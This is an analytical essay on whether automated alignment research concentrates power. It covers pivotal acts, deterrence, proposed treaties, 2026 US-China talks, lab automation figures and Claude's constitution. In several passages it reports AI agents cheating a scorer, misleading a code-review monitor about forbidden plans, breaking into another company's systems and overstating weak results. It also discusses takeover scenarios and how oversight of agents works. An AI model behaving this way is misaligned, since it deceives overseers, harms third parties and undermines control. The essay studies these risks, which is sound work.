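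Any successful alignment method would give power to whoever controls the aligned systems, regardless of who found the method. This reply narrows the objection to automated alignment research more than any other. If a professor solved intent alignment without any help from AI, companies and governments could use her method to build obedient systems that could replace their staff. Refusing to automate alignment research would not prevent this. It also would not stop a company from automating the rest of its AI research, which would bring most of the same power with less assurance that the systems would behave.

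But how people find the method affects who holds power when they do. The professor could publish her result, and many developers might adopt it at once. She would not have a large number of research systems or a head start in using them. A laboratory that found the same method by automating its research would already own such systems, would have learned to operate without much of its staff, and might be months ahead of anyone who could check what it was doing.

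## Whether research automation still coerces rivals and governments, 2024 to 2026

A laboratory that discovers a good alignment method can publish it. Any number of developers can then use it, and each can decide whether to do so. Their data centres keep running, their governments lose no powers, and a developer that dislikes the method can go back to the old one. Nobody can opt out of a pivotal act like this. If automated research leaves developers this free to choose, it has an advantage over a pivotal act, whatever the laboratory's motives.

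Developers have adopted safety research voluntarily before. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on human preferences, and within a few years almost every company that sold a chatbot used some version of it. But the method also made chatbots much more useful, so companies would have wanted it even if they hadn't cared about safety.

### What voluntary adoption requires

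Research spreads like this only if the laboratory shares its results, other people can check them, and developers can afford to use them.

A laboratory may not want to share a method that makes AI more obedient, because the method is worth money and could help a dictatorship as much as a careful competitor. The laboratory could also publish its results but keep the system that produced them, so everyone else would always get the results a few months late.

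Safety research is harder to check when AI does it. An outside team may need a model as capable as the laboratory's own to find out whether a method still works at that level of capability. If an American company offered a Chinese developer a safety method that the company's AI had written, the developer would reasonably want to know whether the code contained a hidden flaw, but might have no way to find out.

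A company one month ahead of its nearest rival cannot add three months of safety work without losing its lead, unless the rival does the same. Every developer would also have to choose the safe method, and the number of developers would grow as training got cheaper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $400,000 in five years, even if chips got no cheaper.

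### Coercion postponed

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent, but well under half of British drivers wore one until the law required it in 1983. The argument for compelling developers of superintelligence to take precautions is stronger, because a careless developer would endanger everybody, while a careless driver mostly endangers himself.

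If some developers refuse the safe methods, others can restrain them, build defences against what they produce, or accept the risk. Christiano put some hope in defences. Restraint means coercion, which the research plan was supposed to avoid. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that solving alignment might only postpone that coercion.

Herd assumes that the first AGIs will follow their operators' instructions. He also expects AI to improve slowly enough that its controllers cannot melt every chip overnight. They would instead have to break into rivals' software and then monitor everyone, which might fail or start a nuclear war, so they would probably hold back. More and more people would then control AGIs able to improve themselves. Any of these people could tell an AGI to hide, build up its strength and take over, and Herd thinks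 the first to try would probably win.

The danger grows with the number of controllers. If each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others, five controllers would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through a decade without an attack, and fifty would have less than a 1 per cent chance. The 1 per cent annual figure is only an illustration, and fear of retaliation might make the true figure much lower. Herd mentions that the world has survived a nuclear standoff so far, though with only nine participants.

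A commenter replied that two parts of the argument conflict. If the first attacker can win by stopping everyone else, then a pivotal act is feasible too, and if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't prevent somebody from building a new AI and displacing it. Herd agreed that both would take the same capabilities, but he worried about who would use them. He expected decent people to put off acting because they hesitate to risk mass destruction, which would let the worst controller move first. This answers the objection, but it makes the argument depend on how controllers behave, which is much harder to predict than what their machines can do.

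Another commenter thought that an aligned superintelligence would at least have to block unsafe rival projects. This would be fine if humanity supported it, but otherwise the AI would have to fight people to protect them, and an AI with a good conscience might refuse. The commenter therefore expected public awareness and regulation to do more for safety than the choice of what to align the AI to. On this view, a successful research programme would still need a mandate from outside the programme before anyone could use its results to stop a reckless developer.

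Herd found none of the suggestions in the comments workable. Even assuming that alignment research succeeds, he concluded that the first group to control an AGI would probably coerce everyone else by attempting a pivotal act, even a risky one, before such systems spread. He hoped that the group would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

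A more hopeful view is that whoever has aligned AI first could build such strong defences and such a large industrial base that any misaligned AI built later would be far outmatched. The leader could do much of this building in space, using resources that nobody owns, without violating anyone's territory. But growth on that scale might also let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival. The rival would have to trust the leader, get a binding agreement, or act before the growth had gone too far.

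### What a rival state would see

A foreign intelligence service watching an automated research project would see a very large data centre, tight security and thousands of copies of an AI doing AI research. The service might find it very hard to tell whether the copies were working on alignment or on weapons. Christiano had warned that states would treat a laboratory with that much hard power as a threat to their existence, and in 2025 three writers developed this warning into a theory of deterrence.

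In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They argue that rivals would feel threatened whether the leading state lost control of its AI and endangered everyone, or kept control and could dictate terms to the rest. Alignment research would remove only the first danger, since proof that an AI reliably obeyed its owners would do little to reassure the people they might use it against.

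Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state might start by spying on the developer's messages. It could then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers covertly disrupt the training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the cooling systems, then fire missiles at the data centre, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists. Burying a data centre would not end the standoff, because construction would take three to five times as long, leaving rivals plenty of time for sabotage.

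*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, because it slows both sides, but also describes several problems with it. Deterrence risks military escalation, and it would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile attacks, a dangerously unstable situation.

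The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak in one important respect, because what MAIM is meant to prevent is harder to detect. Satellites can detect the launch that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent within minutes, but AI research may go too far gradually and leave little to photograph. A state that attacked early might destroy a harmless project, and one that waited for certainty might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the risk of misreading, and propose that states agree in advance what each kind of sabotage means, admit inspectors, and perhaps use AI to inspect a facility and report only whether it is complying.

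In this scenario the laboratory has not coerced anybody, since its rivals make the threats. But it chose a project that it could expect them to threaten, and the people living near its data centre had no part in that choice. The threat does have a benefit, because a controller whom several governments can disable does not have a decisive strategic advantage. This reduces domination, at least for the governments capable of sabotage. People in Kenya or Bolivia would still depend on the goodwill of whichever powers were deterring one another.

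### Safety research behind a national lead

Two influential essays of 2024 made a lead over rivals part of the plan. One was *Situational Awareness*, published that June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI. He expected automated AI research to compress a decade of progress into a year or less and, like Leike, wanted early systems to automate alignment research. He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to slow down for safety when it had to, which he thought a lead of two years would allow but a lead of two months would not. He expected the American government to be running the effort by 2027 or 2028. Once America was clearly going to win, he argued, it could offer China and others a share of the benefits in exchange for giving up the race.

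That October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar for an alliance in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than fighting. The essay is mostly about those benefits and does not present the coalition as a way to do alignment research. But Anthropic was working on automating that research, so a lead for the coalition could also have been a lead in that work.

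Scher and colleagues list Amodei's essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Slowing opponents requires coercion, such as export controls that forbid willing sellers to supply willing buyers. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both propose offers that a weaker country would be unwise to refuse, so its consent would hardly be voluntary. Amodei's coalition would be better authorised, since several elected governments would have to agree to it, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan needed only one. Neither plan would give the citizens of excluded countries any say.

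Hendrycks and colleagues think such a bid would fail. They discuss an American proposal for a new Manhattan Project, which would gather the country's AI chips and best researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot the compound, many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would act before the United States could dictate terms. This objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's project than to Amodei's coalition, which might spread its work over several countries, but China would have the same reason to sabotage either.

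### MIRI's turn to treaties

By 2024 the best-known advocates of pivotal acts were arguing for coercion by governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ban on large training runs, and said states should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data centre. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, because it now thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI had given up the premise that no human institution could stop the AI race, or was at least prepared to bet that one could.

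Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, propose a detailed version of such a ban. Their agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetical operations), require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by early 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on training useless.

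The agreement is meant to stop progress before anyone has an AI that can automate AI research, so it would rule out Leike's plan while it lasted. Scher and colleagues grant that automating alignment research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today. They still call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", because early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem, and those capable enough to solve it may not be safe. People would have to do most of the alignment research during the halt, which might last decades. The conditions for ending it could include years of demonstrated success at solving alignment problems, and a single, internationally monitored project for whatever came next.

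In this scheme the United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its governing council. Other countries could join the agreement, and powerful ones might later join the council. Those that refused would face limits on chip imports, then sanctions, then whatever other means members had of disrupting a dangerous project. At its most severe, enforcement might involve a government destroying somebody else's chips, much like the pivotal act Yudkowsky once used as an example. But governments would have published the rules beforehand, a state could avoid the attack by complying, and more than one actor would have agreed to the policy.

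The two founding members contain just over a fifth of the world's people, and those in China cannot vote their government out. The council would therefore only partly meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard of democratic consent when it was founded. Scher and colleagues want few parties to be able to change the agreement so that it stays flexible, but this also means that most members could not change the rules they live under.

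They acknowledge that governments could misuse chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but reply that the present course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. This is a fair answer to anyone who supports keeping research inside one laboratory. It is less convincing against a plan in which many developers share methods and hold similar systems, though that plan faces Herd's problem of too many controllers.

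Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues try to address the suspicion of cheating with inspectors inside data centres, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or progress in training one model across many sites, could make checking much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft agreement, leaves open exactly which research a treaty should forbid. It also points out that the choice of inspectors affects political support for a treaty and the risk of leaking secrets. Political support is the larger obstacle, since Scher and colleagues say that neither Washington nor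 Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments did resume talks on AI in 2026. Their previous official dialogue was in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start another, and the Chinese commerce ministry counts a session during trade talks that September as the first (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). After the leaders' summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

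The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree how serious one must be before they tell the other side. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as adding in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release.

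Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. It is unclear whether the dialogue round due by November took place. The leaders expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

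None of this limits what either country may train. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump said around the same time that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". American policy in late 2026 was therefore closer to Amodei's 2024 strategy than to MIRI's treaty, at least in its use of chip controls to protect a lead.

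Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A working incident channel would fit the first stage, but governments can run a hotline for decades without agreeing to halt anything. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give other countries a say they lack in talks between two governments.

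### Four cases on the five tests

The table compares a unilateral pivotal act, a halt under a treaty like MIRI's draft, automated research that a laboratory keeps to itself, and automated research whose results it shares. Each plan is scored as if it works as intended. The scores are judgments, and some are close.

| Test | Unilateral act | Treaty-backed halt | Research kept in-house | Research shared |
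|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Fails: owners lose their chips against their will | Partly: members agree, but outsiders may face force | Partly: nobody loses property, but nobody agreed to the controller's power | Passes: each developer chooses whether to adopt the results |
| Authorisation | Fails: one actor decides | Partly: governments approve it, but two of them run it | Partly: the law allows the research, but no public body approved the power it brings | Partly: the same, though more actors hold the power |
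| Accountability | Fails: nobody can remove the actor | Partly: some members' voters can remove their governments | Fails: outsiders cannot remove the controller | Partly: rivals can check the work and catch up, but cannot remove anyone |
| Publicity | Fails: a warning would let rivals prepare | Passes: the rules are public, though some inspections are not | Fails: outsiders learn what the laboratory tells them | Passes: anyone can read the results |
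| Reversibility | Partly: factories can replace the chips if the actor lets them | Passes: governments can allow training again | Partly: it destroys nothing, but a large lead might become permanent | Partly: developers can drop a method, but nobody can unpublish it |

Research kept in-house would pass the consent test if domination did not count. The treaty's pass on the reversibility test is also disputable. Governments could lift the halt, but they could not restore the years of medical progress people might have lost to it, and officials who had spent decades monitoring chips might not want to stop.

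The scores for shared research depend on no developer refusing the safe methods. If one refuses and the others accept the risk, the others remain free but may die as a result. If a group of states shuts down that developer's project under published rules, shared research gets the treaty's lower score for consent. If the leading laboratory shuts it down on its own authority, that is a unilateral act, although the laboratory would have a better alignment method than Yudkowsky expected anyone to have.

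A national or allied lead is hard to place in the table because it combines parts of several cases. The leading countries keep the research to themselves and restrict their opponents' access to chips, under the authority of governments those opponents did not elect. Amodei's coalition would score higher on consent as more countries joined willingly, but less so if they joined mainly out of fear of its weapons.

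A laboratory cannot create a treaty by itself, and in November 2026 the two governments that would have to lead one were discussing hotlines. But without anyone else's permission, it can publish its methods, let outsiders test them on its best models, and help poorer developers pay to use them. Each of these steps would move it from the in-house column towards the shared one, though publishing could also lose it the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

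## How much power automated research has given the laboratories by 2026

The argument that a research system gives its controller decisive power assumes that the system can do most of the research and that rivals are too far behind to catch up. People who made this argument in 2024 and 2025 had little evidence for either assumption. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published figures on how much of their research was being done by AI, and a few outside groups had tested similar agents or tried to work out what the figures implied.

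### Faults that a test can score

Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, has run two direct tests of his idea. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The team, which included Leike, gave the same reason for automating the work as he had in 2022. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten familiar faults in small models from other developers. The faults included sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

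Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, chose one to try, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to a monitor, which ran on the same model as the agents. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

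Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. Raising a model from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, would close three quarters of the gap. For each fault, they combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

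The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's own summary, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues gave 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The team turned the participants' 30 ideas into code and scored them on the same tests. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals.

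Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt each and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. The 20 per cent figure for deception is also an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best of those proposals. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

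Each agent in the search cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the GPUs. Anthropic has published the software that organises the agents, so other developers can use it and check the results. The project is close to the shared research that did best on the five tests, except that the agents ran on Claude, and Anthropic decides who may use Claude.

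Another experiment resembled Leike's chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model by a general measure of capability, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic eventually released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

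Monitoring found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that a later system might try harder.

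### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of all its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the levels come from a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, which runs from no AI involvement to AI that works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which AI was fully autonomous.

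Even if machines did that 26 per cent of the work instantly and unaided, the simplified staffing calculation would give only 1.35 times the output, and these tasks still take up a supervisor's time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic also made the measurement itself, inferring the levels from Slack messages and other internal records and using its own models to do the rating.

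According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 per cent. When work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true shares may be higher. The higher safety share in automated research gives some support to Leike's claim that automation would help the smaller field more. Still, most of the automated research was making AI more capable, so a controller who wanted power would not have to redirect much of it.

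About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it was taken, and a separate automated review referred about 50 cases a week to people. An employee who might have refused an order or reported wrongdoing would see very little of what the agents did.

In 2026, agents that laboratories were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Ghaffary reports one such case in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face. A plan can therefore violate other people's property even if no one intends coercion. Such incidents are also evidence against the controller's power, since someone who cannot keep agents within a test cannot rely on them to carry out a plan.

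OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

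OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), the post with these claims, that AGI "must be democratically governed" and that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside laboratories. Publishing the figures helps on the publicity test, but OpenAI chose what to measure. The claims are harder to dismiss as advertising because the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seemed worried by them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

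### What outsiders found

Agents did much worse when an outside group gave them questions with no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two teams whose papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for GPUs, and access to the open web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the resulting papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

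The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those of the original teams, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. In both projects, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without receiving an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the study.

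Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They had not yet tried the newest models, which may do better.

Their main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had beaten the human proposals in Anthropic's study. Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the results. The agents in Anthropic's study learned from a program, after half an hour of training, whether they were doing better. The agents in the outside test had no such way to find out whether they had asked a good question or should start again. Planning research requires that kind of judgment, so laboratory staff still have some leverage.

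Much alignment research is of this kind. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training pushes agents away from mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones they miss. Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a second agent may not catch them. Alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* said they had no standard test of a model's readiness to do alignment research. Without one, controllers could more easily trust a misaligned system, as Kokotajlo feared.

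Outsiders have had few chances to check the companies' claims directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR questioned the company's survey evidence because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. The review covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it does not verify the September figures.

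*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not show how much real work AI has taken over or whether it speeds up safety research as much as other AI research. Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators could improve the evidence.

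### How far ahead the leaders are

A laboratory with a good research system still lacks decisive power if several others have systems nearly as good. Public comparisons in 2026 showed small gaps. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI (2026) includes ratings from the Arena Leaderboard, where people vote between models and each model is rated like a chess player. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters prefer its model's answer about 53 times in 100. China's DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, which means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 times in 100.

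The best model that anyone could download was 3.3 per cent behind the best closed one, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. This growth is some evidence that power will concentrate, but the gap was still small. A government or university that lost access to the leading companies' models could have run a fairly good substitute on its own computers.

These ratings are an imperfect guide to power because votes on chatbot answers do not measure how well a model does AI research. The leaderboard also compares models that companies have released, while a controller's advantage would come mostly from unreleased ones. If Kokotajlo was right about the delay before companies announce new capabilities, a laboratory could have been further ahead than its public ranking suggested, though its rivals may have been holding back models too.

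The lead from better methods is also limited, because a rival can make up for worse methods with more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. For the whole training process, the estimates range from about a 3.5-fold to a 10-fold reduction each year. At those rates, a rival whose methods were six months out of date could match the leader by using between 1.9 and 3.2 times as much computing, which a company or state with plenty of chips might manage.

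With leads this short, no laboratory seems close to being able to impose its will on everyone else. If one misused its research system, its customers could go elsewhere, and competitors could use their own capable AI to investigate or resist. But the alternatives would all be large AI companies, and most of the world's people would have no say in how any of them behaved.

### If research speed compounds

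A short lead can still become decisive if AI makes AI research faster and the faster research produces better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of this loop, a 1 per cent gain in AI capabilities raises a laboratory's effective research effort by *e* per cent, a 1 per cent rise in that effort eventually improves algorithms by *r* per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by *c* per cent. If *e* × *r* × *c* is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or chips. If it is less than 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before.

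Full automation would therefore not guarantee an explosion in capabilities. Progress could slow even if machines did all the research, because new ideas become harder to find. The loop could also pass the threshold while people were still doing part of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They calculate that a point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, roughly 60 per cent of what the loop needs. At that rate, if a laboratory made its research 10 per cent more productive, the resulting AI would add about another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, for a total gain of about 25 per cent. At the 15 per cent threshold, each round would add another 10 per cent indefinitely.

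The team describes the calculation as rough. Its members work mainly at universities and METR, but their 9 per cent estimate depends on reports from inside the industry of how much AI helps engineers. They also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

Rapid progress alone would not show that AI research had passed the threshold of self-amplification. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone could see it accelerate. It could also move quickly for other reasons, such as a large purchase of chips.

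Suppose two laboratories each make one unit of progress a month, and one is six months behind, a gap of six units. Then the leader's research system doubles its pace. Over the next six months the leader gains twelve units and the follower six, so the gap grows to twelve. The follower then reaches the point at which its own pace doubles. It is still six months behind, but six months now amounts to twice as much progress. If the pace kept doubling, the same six-month lag could eventually separate an ordinary company from one that could disable its rivals. The acceleration that Davidson thinks possible would have this effect.

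Several things could prevent it. The follower might copy the leader's methods, or a government might step in. Research also needs chips for experiments, and cleverer agents would still have to wait for those experiments to run. Experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI might also improve only some parts of the work. If training a model involved two processes that each used half the computing, and AI cut the computing needed for one of them a thousandfold, the total would fall by only about half.

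Even a sustained acceleration might give the controller less power than Davidson and colleagues fear, because it could remain narrow. AI might become extremely good at optimising training code, where a program can check every result, without becoming much better at persuasion or military planning. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a serious possibility, and the difference between the agents' results on scored and unscored research is consistent with it. But they also think that progress on easily checked tasks could eventually lead to progress on others. Programs can also test code for breaking into computers, so even narrow progress could improve hacking.

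Revenue could also widen a company's lead, without requiring secrecy or an attack on anyone. A company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and trains a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening.

They found no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI researchers, and they want companies to publish it. Without such figures, the people who control a research system would probably be the first to know that the loop had become self-sustaining, and could decide whom to tell.

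## Rules meant to bind whoever controls the research system, 2025 to 2026

A promise by a laboratory's leaders limits their power only if they cannot withdraw it at will. In 2025 and 2026, laboratories, legislators and researchers proposed or adopted four kinds of limits: rules trained into the AI, checks inside the company, laws, and ownership by several governments. The strength of each limit depends on whom it binds, who can change it, and whether outsiders would notice a breach.

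### Rules trained into the model

Anthropic trains Claude on a document describing the character and priorities it wants the model to have. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, counts a global takeover by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, quotes a passage comparing Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

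Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether others can check that power and undo it, and whether the person is acting openly. These questions overlap with all of the five tests except consent. Anthropic also gives Claude a few rules that no instruction can override, one of which forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

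Suppose an executive asks Claude to train a hidden loyalty into its successor, and Claude refuses. An engineer who refused the same order could tell a journalist, but Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. It also wants Claude to accept legitimate correction and retraining. Even if Anthropic were engaged in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should stop helping but should not deceive its operators, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. The executive could therefore keep the refusal private and retrain the model or try another one.

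Anthropic has good reason for these restrictions, since a model that could overrule its makers might have the wrong values or be misled by false evidence. But they leave Anthropic in control of any rule in the model meant to restrain the company. Anthropic writes the rule, trains the model to follow it and decides whether the training worked. As Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* puts it, the company "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". According to Lawfare, Anthropic also has the most authority of those whose instructions Claude follows. Lawfare objects to borrowing the prestige of constitutional law for a corporate product. Citizens can sometimes enforce a real constitution in court, but Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's document as a tool for alignment and not a source of legal liability.

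The rule is still worth having. It should stop an engineer, a spy or a customer who can't alter the training. An executive who can alter it would need help from people who might disclose what was happening. Publication also helps, because readers would quickly notice if Anthropic deleted the clause about itself, but they might never notice if it trained an internal model on a different text.

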